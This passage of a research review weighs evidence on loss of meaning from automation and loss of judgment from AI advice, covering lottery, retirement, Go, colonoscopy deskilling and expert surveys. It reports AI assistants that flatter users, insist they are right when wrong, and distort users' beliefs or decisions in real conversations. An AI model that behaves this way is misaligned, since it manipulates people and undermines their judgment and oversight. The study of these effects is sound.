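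Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020), in *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, surveyed Swedish lottery players between 5 and 22 years after a draw. Because chance decided who won, any later difference between winners and similar players who won less was probably due to the prize. More than a decade later, people who had won a lot were still more satisfied with their lives, although the effects on day-to-day happiness and mental health were smaller. Related research on Swedish winners found that their annual earnings fell by only about 1 per cent of the prize, or roughly $1,000 a year for a prize of $100,000, so most of them carried on working. They may have valued their jobs for more than the pay, but they also remained needed, so their contentment is weak evidence about people whom nobody needs.

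### Retirement

Retired people come closer to a test, because they give up their part in the economy but usually keep an income and a respectable place in society. Paul and colleagues' figures in the table suggest a real loss. Retired people had much less company and activity than employed people and felt less useful to others. In studies that compared them directly with the unemployed, they felt somewhat more useful (*d* = 0.25) and had much more status (*d* = 0.72).

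Yet retired people do not seem to lack purpose. In the Global Flourishing Study, they averaged 7.80 on understanding their purpose, slightly above employees, and were also more satisfied with their lives. *Well-being balance and lived experiences* reports that retirees and homemakers, taken together, had higher well-being than employed people (*d* = 0.30). They also scored higher on a measure of providing for and nurturing others, so some of them may be needed more at home than they were at work.

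Older people differ from younger ones in many ways, including how religious they are, so comparing averages can mislead. *The Effects of Retirement on Sense of Purpose in Life* (Yemiscigil, Powdthavee and Whillans, 2021) avoids part of this problem by using the ages at which Americans can claim a state pension. People become much more likely to retire at those ages, and there is no other obvious reason for their sense of purpose to change just then. The researchers concluded that retirement increased people's sense of purpose. Most of the gain was among poorer people who had retired from jobs they disliked, which supports Danaher's low opinion of much paid work.

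Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2014), in *Changing Identity*, followed Germans who went straight from long-term unemployment into retirement. They became considerably more satisfied with their lives, even though their days and incomes changed very little and nobody needed their labour any more than before. This was probably because they no longer felt they were failing to do what society expected of people their age, which suggests that being unneeded hurts much less when people aren't ashamed of it.

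Retirement is an imperfect guide to a world without work, for two reasons. First, a retired plumber can look back on forty years in which people needed him, unlike a 20-year-old who never finds anything useful to do. Second, the plumber's grandchildren, his neighbours and perhaps his ill wife may still depend on him. Retirement is therefore good evidence that people can live meaningfully without being needed in the economy, at least after a working life, but poor evidence about what Bostrom calls deep redundancy, in which their families would not need them either.

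### Richer countries report less meaning

Wealth may free people from having to struggle, but Shigehiro Oishi and Ed Diener's *Residents of Poor Nations Have a Greater Sense of Meaning in Life* (2014) found that people in richer countries were less likely to say their lives had meaning, even though life satisfaction was higher there. The study used a 2007 poll of more than 140,000 people in 132 countries. The poll asked people whether they felt that their lives had "an important purpose or meaning", according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Residents of Poorer Nations Find Greater Meaning in Life*.

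Oishi and Diener suggest that people in poor countries find more meaning in life because they are more religious, and religion helps them make sense of hardship. Another possible explanation is that their families depend on them for food. Religion accounted for part of the difference between poor and rich countries even after Oishi and Diener allowed for education, individualism and the number of children people have. If they are right, people in a rich society could lose meaning even if they kept their jobs, and religion could help them keep it if they lost their jobs.

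The more recent survey shows much the same pattern. Indonesians averaged 8.87 on understanding their purpose and Kenyans 8.51, compared with 6.99 for Americans and 5.67 for the Japanese. In *The Global Flourishing Study*, VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues (2025) call the negative relationship between meaning and national income striking, but say they are not claiming that income lowers meaning. They too suspect that declining religion explains much of the relationship, and they warn that translation and response habits differ between countries. The results also depend on the measure used. In *Global Trends of Mean and Inequality in Multidimensional Wellbeing*, which covers 2009 to 2019, Iceland scores 0.83 for purpose and Norway 0.80, about the same as Indonesia's 0.79.

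These comparisons show that meaning does not grow with wealth. But they are weak evidence about whether meaning depends on being needed, because rich and poor countries differ in many other ways and most adults in rich countries still have jobs.

### Go and chess after the machines won

In Go, a machine surpassed the best human players almost overnight. The game lost its meaning for Lee Sedol, who retired in 2019, three years after his match with AlphaGo, explaining that even if he became the top player, there was now something he could not defeat. His case shows that someone can lose meaning in this way while still having wealth, fame and company. But nobody had ever needed Lee's moves the way a patient needs a nurse. He lost the chance to be the best, or perhaps his belief that great players were discovering something no one else could, and few people have either of these to lose.

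Most other professionals kept playing and improved. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) used a Go program stronger than any human to judge the quality of 5.8 million moves that professionals had made since 1950. Quality changed little for decades, then rose after superhuman programs appeared. Players also made new moves more often, and these tended to be better than earlier new moves.

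Players who had stopped caring would probably not have studied as much as this required. But Shin and colleagues measured how well people played, not how they felt about it, and someone can play better while enjoying it less. Professionals also had to learn from the programs to keep up with rivals who did, so competition may explain their effort just as well as love of the game.

Chess gives a longer record. The computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and by the end of 2022 the website Chess.com had more than 100 million registered members. Many of those accounts are inactive, and the pandemic and a popular television series both helped membership grow, but people clearly did not abandon chess when machines became better at it. Frey is right that we can learn little from this about back-office accounting. It lends some support to Danaher's virtual utopia, although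 almost all of these players also have work, school or other commitments outside the game.

### Using generative AI at work

Evidence about AI's effect on motivation is recent, and most of it covers only a few hours or weeks. *Human-Generative AI Collaboration Enhances Task Performance but Undermines Human's Intrinsic Motivation* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest warning. In four online experiments with about 3,500 people, some participants used a chatbot for a first task, such as writing an email or a performance review, and then did a different task alone. The chatbot improved their work on the first task, but on the second they reported less interest and more boredom than people who had worked alone throughout. They also reported feeling more in control.

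That drop might mean that AI had taken the satisfaction out of the work, or only that working alone seems dull after having had help. In the second case, the participants may have missed the help without losing anything that mattered to them. Either way, a short task for an online survey was unlikely to have meant much to them before they used AI.

People may also feel less ownership of work they do with AI. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, a 2025 preprint by Kosmyna and colleagues, 54 people wrote essays with a chatbot, with a search engine or unaided, and the chatbot users felt the least ownership of their essays. This resembles what Nyholm and Danaher call an achievement gap, and it suggests that people notice the gap themselves.

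Other studies have found that people felt better about their work or study when they used AI. Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2025), in *The Cybernetic Teammate*, randomly assigned 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble to develop product ideas with or without AI, either alone or in pairs. Those with AI reported more excitement and enthusiasm, and less anxiety and frustration. Some university English teachers interviewed for *From Adoption to Continuance* said they became more interested in their work as they learned to use AI. One used it to produce examples, beyond the teacher's own experience, of how people from different countries negotiate, and more students joined in. *Effects of generative artificial intelligence on students' learning motivation* cites similar results among students, including Iranian learners of English who wrote more accurately and felt more motivated when their lessons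 used ChatGPT. Students are a favourable case because a learner who gets help from AI still has to know English afterwards.

Some of these differences may depend on how much control people have over their use of the system. *Workplace AI Usage, Intrinsic Motivation, and Job Burnout* argues that people find work interesting when they feel competent and free to make their own decisions, and that AI may undermine this. *Artificial Intelligence and Employee Innovation*, a review of the research, concludes that the effect depends on whether workers experience AI as a helper or as a replacement and a form of surveillance. The teachers chose when to use AI and could reject its output. The benefits officer would fall behind if she did either, so the more positive results may not apply to her.

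Moreover, all of these people were still needed. The professionals had to choose which product ideas to develop, and the teachers had classes to teach. The research shows how AI changes the experience of having a job. That matters as long as people have jobs, but the research can't show what happens when a company no longer needs anyone to type requests to the AI.

### When nobody around you works

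Most of these studies cover jobless people in societies where people are expected to work, so they may overstate the harm of redundancy. Andrew Clark's *Unemployment as a Social Norm* (2003) offers some support for this. Using a British household survey, he found that unemployment hurt people less when more of those around them, including their partners, were unemployed too. If machines made everyone redundant, much of the shame of being unemployed might disappear.

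The studies could also understate the harm. An unemployed man today can hope for another job, and he lives among nurses, bus drivers and teachers whose work keeps his town going. Children there see adults doing work that matters. If nobody did such work, people might lose habits and ambitions that even the jobless now pick up from others.

Marienthal and the Rohingya camp are the closest examples of communities without work. In Marienthal, misery was widespread even though almost everyone was out of work. In the camp, only 11 per cent of the refugees in the trial had worked in the previous month, and a job still improved their lives. So the harm of being without work does not simply vanish when it becomes normal, though having one of the few jobs available may have brought some prestige. Both communities were also poor, and the refugees had fled mass violence and could not move freely, so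 neither community resembles a comfortable society that has automated its work and expects to stay rich.

The evidence so far suggests that most of the loss people suffer without jobs probably comes from shame, poverty and empty days, which a rich society could do a good deal about. It doesn't show how much of the rest comes from being unneeded. *Man's Search for Meaning: The Case of Legos* (Ariely, Kamenica and Prelec, 2008), which reports a small experiment, suggests that some of it may. The researchers paid students to assemble toy figures, with less money for each successive one. Students built about 11 figures on average when the experimenter left the finished ones on the desk, but only about 7 when he took each one apart in front of them while they built the next. The pay was the same and nobody needed the figures in either case, but obvious futility made students stop sooner.

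The most informative test would be a larger, longer version of the refugee trial, run in a place where people were already comfortable. Everyone would receive the same income. One group would do work that others depended on, while another would do equally difficult, sociable and respected work, knowing that a machine could produce the same result at once. If both groups found their lives equally meaningful after several years, there would be little reason to think that redundancy itself destroys meaning, and the case for treating redundancy as the deeper danger would be much weaker. If the second group steadily lost its sense of purpose despite the money, company and respect, a basic income or leisure culture could not be relied on to prevent the same loss in everyone else.

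## Whether people stop judging when AI advises them

The worry about lost judgment is easier to test than the worry about redundancy, because people already take advice from AI and an experimenter can make the advice wrong on purpose. Suppose the benefits officer now accepts almost every recommendation. She may have learned that the system is usually right and sensibly decided to save her time for the files that look odd, or she may have stopped weighing the files at all. Her manager can't tell which from the list of acceptances.

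Researchers call reliance on advice appropriate when a person follows good advice and rejects bad advice. A high rate of agreement isn't enough to establish that. Suppose a system makes 100 recommendations and 90 are right. One officer accepts those 90 and overrides the other ten, so she decides every case correctly. A second officer also accepts 90, but picks them at random. On average he accepts nine bad recommendations and overrides nine good ones, so he decides only 82 cases correctly. A third officer accepts everything and gets 90 right, so careless overriding can be worse than none. To tell these officers apart, someone has to know which recommendations were wrong and check how often each officer followed the wrong ones.

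### Following wrong advice

Long before chatbots existed, psychologists began studying automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it as carefully as the case requires. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, argue that chatbots can produce something broader, which they call "cognitive surrender". A person who surrenders takes the machine's answer as her own and stops thinking, unlike someone using a calculator, who hands over one step but keeps thinking about the problem.

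In the experiments, 1,372 people answered questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each of which has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people answer 10. Participants could consult a chatbot as often as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, each time with a short, confident explanation.

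In the first experiment, 359 people answered seven questions each. People without the chatbot got 46 per cent right, while those with access to it got 71 per cent right when it was correct and 32 per cent when it was wrong. They consulted it on just over half the questions, and when they did, they followed 93 per cent of its right answers and 80 per cent of its wrong ones, so they were only slightly able to tell good advice from bad. They were also more confident than people working alone (77 against 65 on a scale of 100), and getting more wrong advice did not noticeably reduce their confidence.

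The figure of 80 per cent overstates the harm, because the chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway, and some participants would have made the same mistakes without it. The fall from 46 to 32 per cent is a better measure. The chatbot also raised scores more when it was right than it lowered them when it was wrong. If *p* is the share of questions it answers correctly, people with access to it would score 71*p* + 31.5(1 − *p*) per cent on average, assuming they used it in the same way whatever its accuracy. That is higher than the unaided score once *p* passes about 0.36. A chatbot that was wrong more often than right could therefore still have raised the average score, so it was reasonable for people to use this one. Shaw and Nave themselves say that surrender can be a rational choice when the machine is better.

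Shaw and Nave also didn't observe whether people had stopped thinking, so "surrender" describes more than they measured. They counted every wrong answer that a participant took from the chatbot as surrender, which happened in 73 per cent of the cases where someone consulted it and it was wrong. But a participant who read the explanation, thought hard and found it convincing would count as surrendering too. *The Behavioural Reflection Test* (2026) describes sustained criticism of how well the test they adapted measures reflection, partly because its classic questions have become familiar. Shaw and Nave's adapted questions should reduce that problem, but people may still care less about a puzzle than about a decision in their own work.

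The later experiments are more relevant to an office. When participants had only 30 seconds per question, those who had consulted a wrong chatbot overrode it and answered correctly 6 per cent of the time. When participants instead earned 20 cents and a lottery ticket for each right answer, and learned at once whether they had been right, the figure was 37 per cent. Since similar people did so much better with more time, incentives and immediate feedback, most of them evidently still had the ability to judge but often didn't use it.

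Judgment includes recognising when one doesn't know enough to decide. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. The questions were about tiny visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, chosen because the language model almost always got them wrong. Participants could decline any question. In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36 per cent of the questions, and people who could ask the AI declined 6 per cent. In a repeat that used wrong answers prepared in advance, the figures were 44 and 3 per cent.

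Access to the AI also made people less accurate and more confident. In the second experiment, people working alone got 28 per cent of the questions right and rated their confidence at 30 out of 100. With AI, they got 10 per cent right and rated their confidence at 76. In some conditions, Marcoccia and colleagues paid ten cents for a right answer and took away ten cents for a wrong one, which made people consult the AI less and answer more accurately. But even when a reminder of the stakes appeared before every question, people with AI declined to answer only 8 per cent of the questions, compared with 41 per cent for people without it. In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically, as it now does in many search engines, and people almost never declined to answer unless money was at stake.

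Their deference was understandable. Chatbots are usually right about films, and nobody had told the participants that the researchers had chosen questions this one would get wrong. Some newer models answered most of the questions correctly, though all of those tested failed on the hardest. But a person who defers to AI because it is usually right still needs a way to notice when it is wrong, which is difficult when its wrong answers are as fluent as its right ones. In a benefits office, "I don't know" might lead an officer to ask the applicant for another document or pass the file to a colleague, and an officer who never feels unsure will do neither.

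People might learn from experience which systems to trust. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss five questions about science, logic and probability with an AI assistant that always argued for either the right answer or the wrong one. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow the reliable assistant 67 per cent of the time and the unreliable one 21 per cent. Without this feedback, the reliable assistant persuaded them 38 per cent of the time and the unreliable one 48 per cent, and the researchers concluded that an assistant's record had made no difference.

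The questions were so hard that a separate group of students, answering without help, averaged 47 per cent, no better than guessing between the two options. People who do no better than chance have little reason to defend their first answer. Participants also had no independent way to detect the assistant's errors, and many real decisions are like this. If the officer wrongly refuses a man, she can learn of her mistake, and that the system is unreliable in cases like his, only if he appeals and she hears the result. Jones and colleagues also found that participants followed AI advisers more often than human ones (83 against 65 per cent), and that flattery was the tactic most closely associated with persuading them.

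Experience makes people less likely to follow mistaken AI advice, but even experienced people often follow it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent.

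### Endoscopists on days without AI

These experiments were all short, so they can't show whether people who rely on AI for months get worse at working alone. The best-known evidence that they do comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. The share of examinations in which they find at least one is a standard measure of how well they search.

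Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that began using AI software to mark suspected growths in late 2021. After that, the date of each examination determined whether the software was switched on. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. The share in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795) to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648). Chance could plausibly account for some of the fall, but the researchers' 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

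The 19 doctors had almost 28 years' experience on average. According to The Hospitalist, the researchers had expected experienced doctors to be less affected, and were surprised that detection rates fell more in centres where they had started higher.

The study had no comparison group of similar doctors who worked without AI throughout, so it cannot separate the software's effect from whatever else changed that winter. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, mentions seasonal variation and a different mix of patients as other possible causes. Patients in the second period were slightly younger, which would lower the number of adenomas, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex. They found no clear change in the number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, though these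 were too rare for the study to rule one out.

Other doctors disputed what the fall meant. In a letter published under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggested that doctors may be reallocating their skills. When software reliably spots growths, doctors get less practice at spotting them but can pay more attention to exposing the whole bowel lining and deciding what to do about each growth. On this view, the change is unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities doctors need when the software is off or wrong, so they should schedule regular practice without it. In the same correspondence, Levartovsky and Kopylov were more worried. They cited an experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled less far across the screen when AI was helping, and took this as a sign that doctors were waiting for the software's marks instead of searching.

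Budzyń and two co-authors replied that they had meant to generate a hypothesis and that better trials should test it. They also pointed out that if AI makes doctors worse on days without it, trials that compare the same doctors with and without AI will exaggerate its benefits.

A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the examinations in which doctors found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

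| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| More experienced doctors (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more while the software was on. Neither group's results differed significantly between the first period and the last, so the doctors didn't seem to have lost skill or learned anything lasting from the AI.

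The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once the software is gone. The Polish doctors had probably got used to the software's help and searched less carefully without it, since people with decades of practice are unlikely to forget in three months what an adenoma looks like. The Norwegian result is weak evidence against deskilling among experts, because the experienced doctors didn't find more growths with AI and so may never have come to depend on it. Several of the less experienced doctors also did very few examinations in the last period.

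Okumura and colleagues followed Japanese doctors for three years and found that their detection without AI did not decline. The commentary *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this a reassuring signal. But the experience doctors ordinarily gain over three years might have hidden a loss of skill. *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians in only one study, the Polish one.

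Patients mostly care whether doctors find their growths, with or without help. Many randomised trials have found that AI raises detection, though *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* notes that doctors using it also remove 39 per cent more of a harmless kind of growth, and that nobody yet knows whether fewer people will die of cancer. A loss of unaided skill might not harm patients if the software were always available and always good, but it would if the system failed or if a new kind of growth appeared that only a practised doctor would notice.

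### People who never learned the skill

The experimental evidence is stronger for Krook's worry that newcomers will never learn to do the task by hand than for the worry that experts will lose skills they already have.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), by Shen and Tamkin, researchers at Anthropic, reports a trial in which 52 mostly junior programmers learned to use an unfamiliar software library. Half could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without it, and the AI group averaged 50 per cent, against 67 per cent for the others. The AI group had not finished the task significantly faster. Within that group, those who asked the assistant to explain ideas did much better on the quiz than those who only had it write the code.

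*Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026) draws on software engineering students' accounts of relying on AI, and concludes that many had stopped evaluating the code and information it gave them. As they evaluated less, they came to need AI more. One student called it an "intelligent gaslighter" because it was often helpful but insisted it was right when it was wrong. These accounts show that people can notice they have stopped judging, dislike it and carry on. They can't establish how common the problem is, or whether weaker students rely on AI more to begin with.

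A school experiment suggests that the design of the AI matters a great deal. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) describes how nearly a thousand Turkish secondary-school students received different kinds of help with mathematics. Those with an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better on practice problems than students without one, but 17 per cent worse on a later exam taken without AI. Others used a version that gave teacher-prepared hints instead of answers. They did 127 per cent better in practice and about as well on the exam as students who had practised without AI. *AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning* (Kestin et al., 2025) reports that Harvard physics students learned more in less time from a carefully designed AI tutor than in a well-taught class. So AI can help people acquire judgment, at least if it makes them do some of the work.

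### Disempowerment in real conversations

Outside the laboratory, people ask AI about their partners, health and quarrels, and these questions rarely have a known correct answer. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues studied about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to see whether anything like the process described in *Gradual Disempowerment* was happening to individuals. Two of the researchers had helped write that earlier paper.

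The researchers looked for three ways a conversation might leave someone with less control over her own life. It might distort her beliefs about reality, for example by confirming that her colleagues are plotting against her. It might replace her value judgments, as when Claude says that her boyfriend is toxic and she should leave him. Or it might lead her to act against her own values, perhaps by sending him a message written by Claude that doesn't say what she would have said. To protect privacy, a Claude model read the conversations and rated each one from no potential for disempowerment to severe potential. The researchers checked its ratings against people's.

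Severe cases were rare. The model classified about one conversation in 1,300 as having severe potential for distorted beliefs, one in 2,100 for distorted value judgments, and one in 6,000 for distorted actions. Milder cases occurred in around one in 50 to one in 70 conversations. A chatbot with 10 million conversations a day would still have about 7,700 with severe potential for distorted beliefs. The rates were highest in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and similar personal matters. They rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not establish why.

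Users tended to rate potentially disempowering conversations more favourably than others. Companies that use ratings to improve their systems could therefore end up training a chatbot to take over people's decisions. Ratings were lower when there were signs that someone had acted on Claude's judgments or sent messages it had written, and some of these people said they regretted it. But people who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still rated the conversations highly, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

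The transcripts leave out most of what we would need to know to conclude that someone had lost her judgment. A woman who asks Claude to write a message to her boyfriend may have thought about him for months and talked to three friends, and may just find writing hard. She may change every word before she sends it, or never send it. The researchers also can't know what she would have decided without Claude. She might have asked a friend who was just as certain and knew even less. "Potential" is therefore the right word for what they measured. The method may also miss slow changes, because someone who asks about every small decision for a year could have hundreds of conversations that each look harmless.

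### When people and AI decide together

Defenders of AI advice can reply that people with AI should be compared with people without it. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) made that comparison, pooling 106 experiments published from 2020 to mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

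Two of the experiments show why. In one, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was right 73 per cent of the time, people 55 per cent, and people with the AI 69 per cent, so people would have done better to accept every answer the AI gave. In the other, people classified pictures of birds. People alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and people with the AI 90 per cent. People who are good at a task seem to know better when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI. Overall, Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI together did better than either alone when people were better at the task, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. They also found losses when the task was to make a decision and signs of gains when it was to create something.

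Those experiments mostly used systems far weaker than today's, so their averages are a poor guide to the present. The pattern is more likely to last, and it is a problem for human oversight. As AI improves, it will outperform people at more tasks, and a person who checks its work will more often make the result worse. Offices that keep human checkers for accuracy will then have a reason to remove them.

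Combining human and AI judgment can still work well when someone divides the task sensibly. In the Swedish MASAI trial, more than 100,000 women had breast screening. For half of them, AI sorted the scans by risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of these scans, and two read the riskiest. Kristina Lång and her colleagues found that this arrangement detected 29 per cent more cancers than the usual practice of having two radiologists read every scan, with 44 per cent less reading. Final results in 2026 showed that it missed no more of the cancers that appear between screenings. The radiologists still made the decisions, and the AI directed their attention to the scans that needed it most.

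### Which losses the evidence reaches

The strongest evidence is that people often fail to use judgment they still have. They follow wrong advice from AI, are overconfident and rarely say that they don't know, but they do better when they have time, a stake in the result and feedback on their mistakes. Deskilling is less certain. Beginners who let AI do the work learn less, at least over hours or weeks. The evidence that experts lose skill comes largely from one study of 19 doctors, and the loss may be temporary.

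Almost none of this evidence concerns people's authority to disagree with the AI. Participants could ignore the chatbot without explaining themselves to anyone, and the doctors could look wherever they liked. Thakur's financial analyst has a different problem, because her managers have made the machine's recommendation the default and given her reasons not to disagree. These studies can show how people use the freedom to disagree, but not whether employers are taking it away. The experiments with a time limit come closest, since an officer whose employer allows her 30 seconds per file can hardly use the formal authority she still has.

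There is even less evidence about answerability. Participants could lose ten cents for a wrong answer, but none had to justify a decision to the person it affected. Yao (2026) argues in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* that an institution can lose the ability to explain and revise its decisions while its results improve and some of its specialists keep their skills. An experiment that just counts right answers would measure only the improvement. Yao's argument is conceptual and includes no measurements, but Shen and Tamkin's quiz gives it some support. The programmers who used AI had handed in working code, but many could not have explained it.

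## How experts and the public rank the two dangers

Experiments can show whether people follow bad advice, but not how much that matters compared with a loss of meaning. Surveys might show this, because researchers can ask the same people about both. In the surveys that come closest to doing so, AI experts rank other dangers, such as weapons and false information, above both loss of judgment and loss of meaning. It is harder to tell which of the two worries them more, because the questions tend to combine them.

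### A panel of 272 experts

The most recent of these surveys is a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks, in three rounds between September and November 2025.

Each expert could choose three risks that they were "most concerned about causing harm over the next 5 years". Weapons and cyberattacks ranked first, chosen by 26.8 per cent, followed by the concentration of power (23.5 per cent) and large-scale disinformation and surveillance (22.1 per cent). An even spread of choices would have given each risk 12.5 per cent, so even the leading risk was far from a consensus. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth. The loss of human agency was outside the top five, as was the devaluation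 of human effort, the item nearest to loss of meaning.

The experts also estimated how severe each risk would be, but only for risks they said they knew about. They divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). For example, giving 60 points to level 2, 30 to level 3 and 10 to level 5 meant an average severity of 0.6 × 2 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.1 × 5 = 2.6, with a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. The experts' average estimates for the five most severe risks were between 3.44 and 3.49 if companies and governments carried on as they were, and overreliance ranked 20th.

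Saeri and colleagues suggest two explanations for the gap between eighth and 20th place. People may find some risks outside their own field especially striking, or they may care about harms that the severity scale leaves out. The scale covered ten kinds of harm, including deaths, financial losses, and damage to privacy, democracy and human rights. An expert could have rated a scheme like Australia's Robodebt as severe because it violated the rights of hundreds of thousands of people. But the scale did not include loss of meaning. If machines did all the work and everyone grew rich but most people found their lives empty, an expert would have had no obvious category for that harm.

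The study had the same problem with the possible mistreatment of AI systems, because its scale covered only harm to people, their property and institutions, and the environment. Saeri and colleagues left that risk out of their main charts and warned readers not to conclude from its low ratings that it was unimportant. They gave no such warning about loss of meaning, though it would be just as appropriate there.

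The experts also estimated the chance of catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments took practical, affordable precautions. Even then, they gave every risk at least a 5 per cent chance, and only five risks more than 10 per cent. Overreliance, loss of agency and devaluation of human effort each fell between 5 and 10 per cent. These figures seem high for the worries discussed here, since a catastrophe meant something like a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which an officer who stops reading her files will not cause by herself. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with a record of accuracy do.

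### How the categories mix the two worries

The definitions of the risks separate them less neatly than their names do. Saeri and colleagues took the 24 categories from an earlier review of 74 lists of AI risks, whose compilers weren't trying to separate meaning from judgment. The table shows what four of the definitions include, and how many of the 272 experts said they had relevant expertise.

| Risk | Judgment or accountability | Meaning | Experts |
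|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | People hand key decisions to AI or lose mental abilities | People can no longer shape a fulfilling life | 127 |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | People trust AI when they should not | Social ties weaken | 111 |
| Economic and cultural devaluation of human effort | – | People appreciate human skills less | 51 |
| Lack of transparency or interpretability | It becomes hard to hold anyone accountable | – | 163 |

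Loss of agency combines the two worries most clearly. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study for a wider audience, mentions people who are "less able to shape a fulfilling life" in its definition. An expert who feared that people would no longer be needed and one who feared that they would no longer make the decisions could both have chosen this item, so a high rank would not have shown which fear was more common.

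Overreliance is also a rough measure of lost judgment, because it includes emotional dependence. Some experts who chose it may have been thinking of a lonely teenager who talks to a chatbot all night, and others of a doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis from an AI. Devaluation of human effort is an equally rough measure of lost meaning. It covers illustrators who lose their income and a culture that grows more uniform, but it doesn't explicitly include people who question their purpose.

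Splitting a worry among several categories can also lower its rank. Suppose that 24 per cent of the experts feared the loss of judgment and accountability most, and that each used one of their three choices on it. If a third of them chose loss of agency, a third overreliance and a third lack of transparency, each item would get 8 per cent. A danger that only 12 per cent of the experts chose would then rank above all three if it had its own category.

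The study is clearer about who should prevent the harm. In its terms, the benefits officer is an AI user and the applicant is an "affected stakeholder". For nearly every risk, the experts rated both groups as highly or extremely vulnerable but gave them moderate responsibility at most. They assigned the most responsibility to companies that build general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Few of the experts, then, would want the officer to take most of the blame for a system she did not design.

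However, Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility as an actor's duty to address a risk, its ability to do so, and its part in causing the harm. They did not ask whom a company should answer to when an applicant wants to know why the office refused him, but they warn that sharing responsibility among many actors can create an "accountability sink", in which none of them really holds it.

### AI researchers in 2023

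An older survey included an item on meaning and one on human decisions. In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published in leading AI conferences or journals. Of these, 1,345 rated how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years: none, a little, substantial or extreme.

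In the journal version of the survey, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) rank the scenarios by how many researchers chose "extreme concern". "Near-full automation of labor makes people struggle to find meaning in their lives" came last. A scenario in which very powerful AI systems with the wrong goals "reduce the role of humans in making decisions" came tenth, just above it. The spread of false information came first, and 86 per cent thought it deserved substantial or extreme concern. Each scenario, including the bottom two, drew substantial or extreme concern from more than 30 per cent.

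The scenario about decisions ranked slightly above the one about loss of meaning, but it describes AI that has escaped its makers' intentions. That is closer to the fear of losing control of AI than to officials losing their judgment in a benefits office. Researchers who worried that well-behaved systems would make officials careless had no scenario to choose.

The scenario about meaning had a different disadvantage, because it required near-full automation. When Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, the combined forecast gave an even chance only by 2116. Many researchers may therefore have thought that near-full automation would not arrive within thirty years, so their low concern doesn't necessarily mean that it wouldn't bother them if it did. The forecast depended heavily on wording. For the similar-sounding question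 of when machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply, it gave an even chance by 2047.

Comparing the scenario about meaning with the one in ninth place avoids this problem, because both begin with near-full automation. In the ninth-place scenario, automation "leaves most people economically powerless", which 47 per cent of the researchers thought deserved substantial or extreme concern. Doubts about whether near-full automation will happen can't explain why this scenario ranked higher, so the researchers must have thought that powerlessness was either more likely to follow from automation or worse. They were only slightly more concerned about it, though, and they answered about a year after ChatGPT appeared, when AI could do far less than it can now.

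### Expectations for 2035

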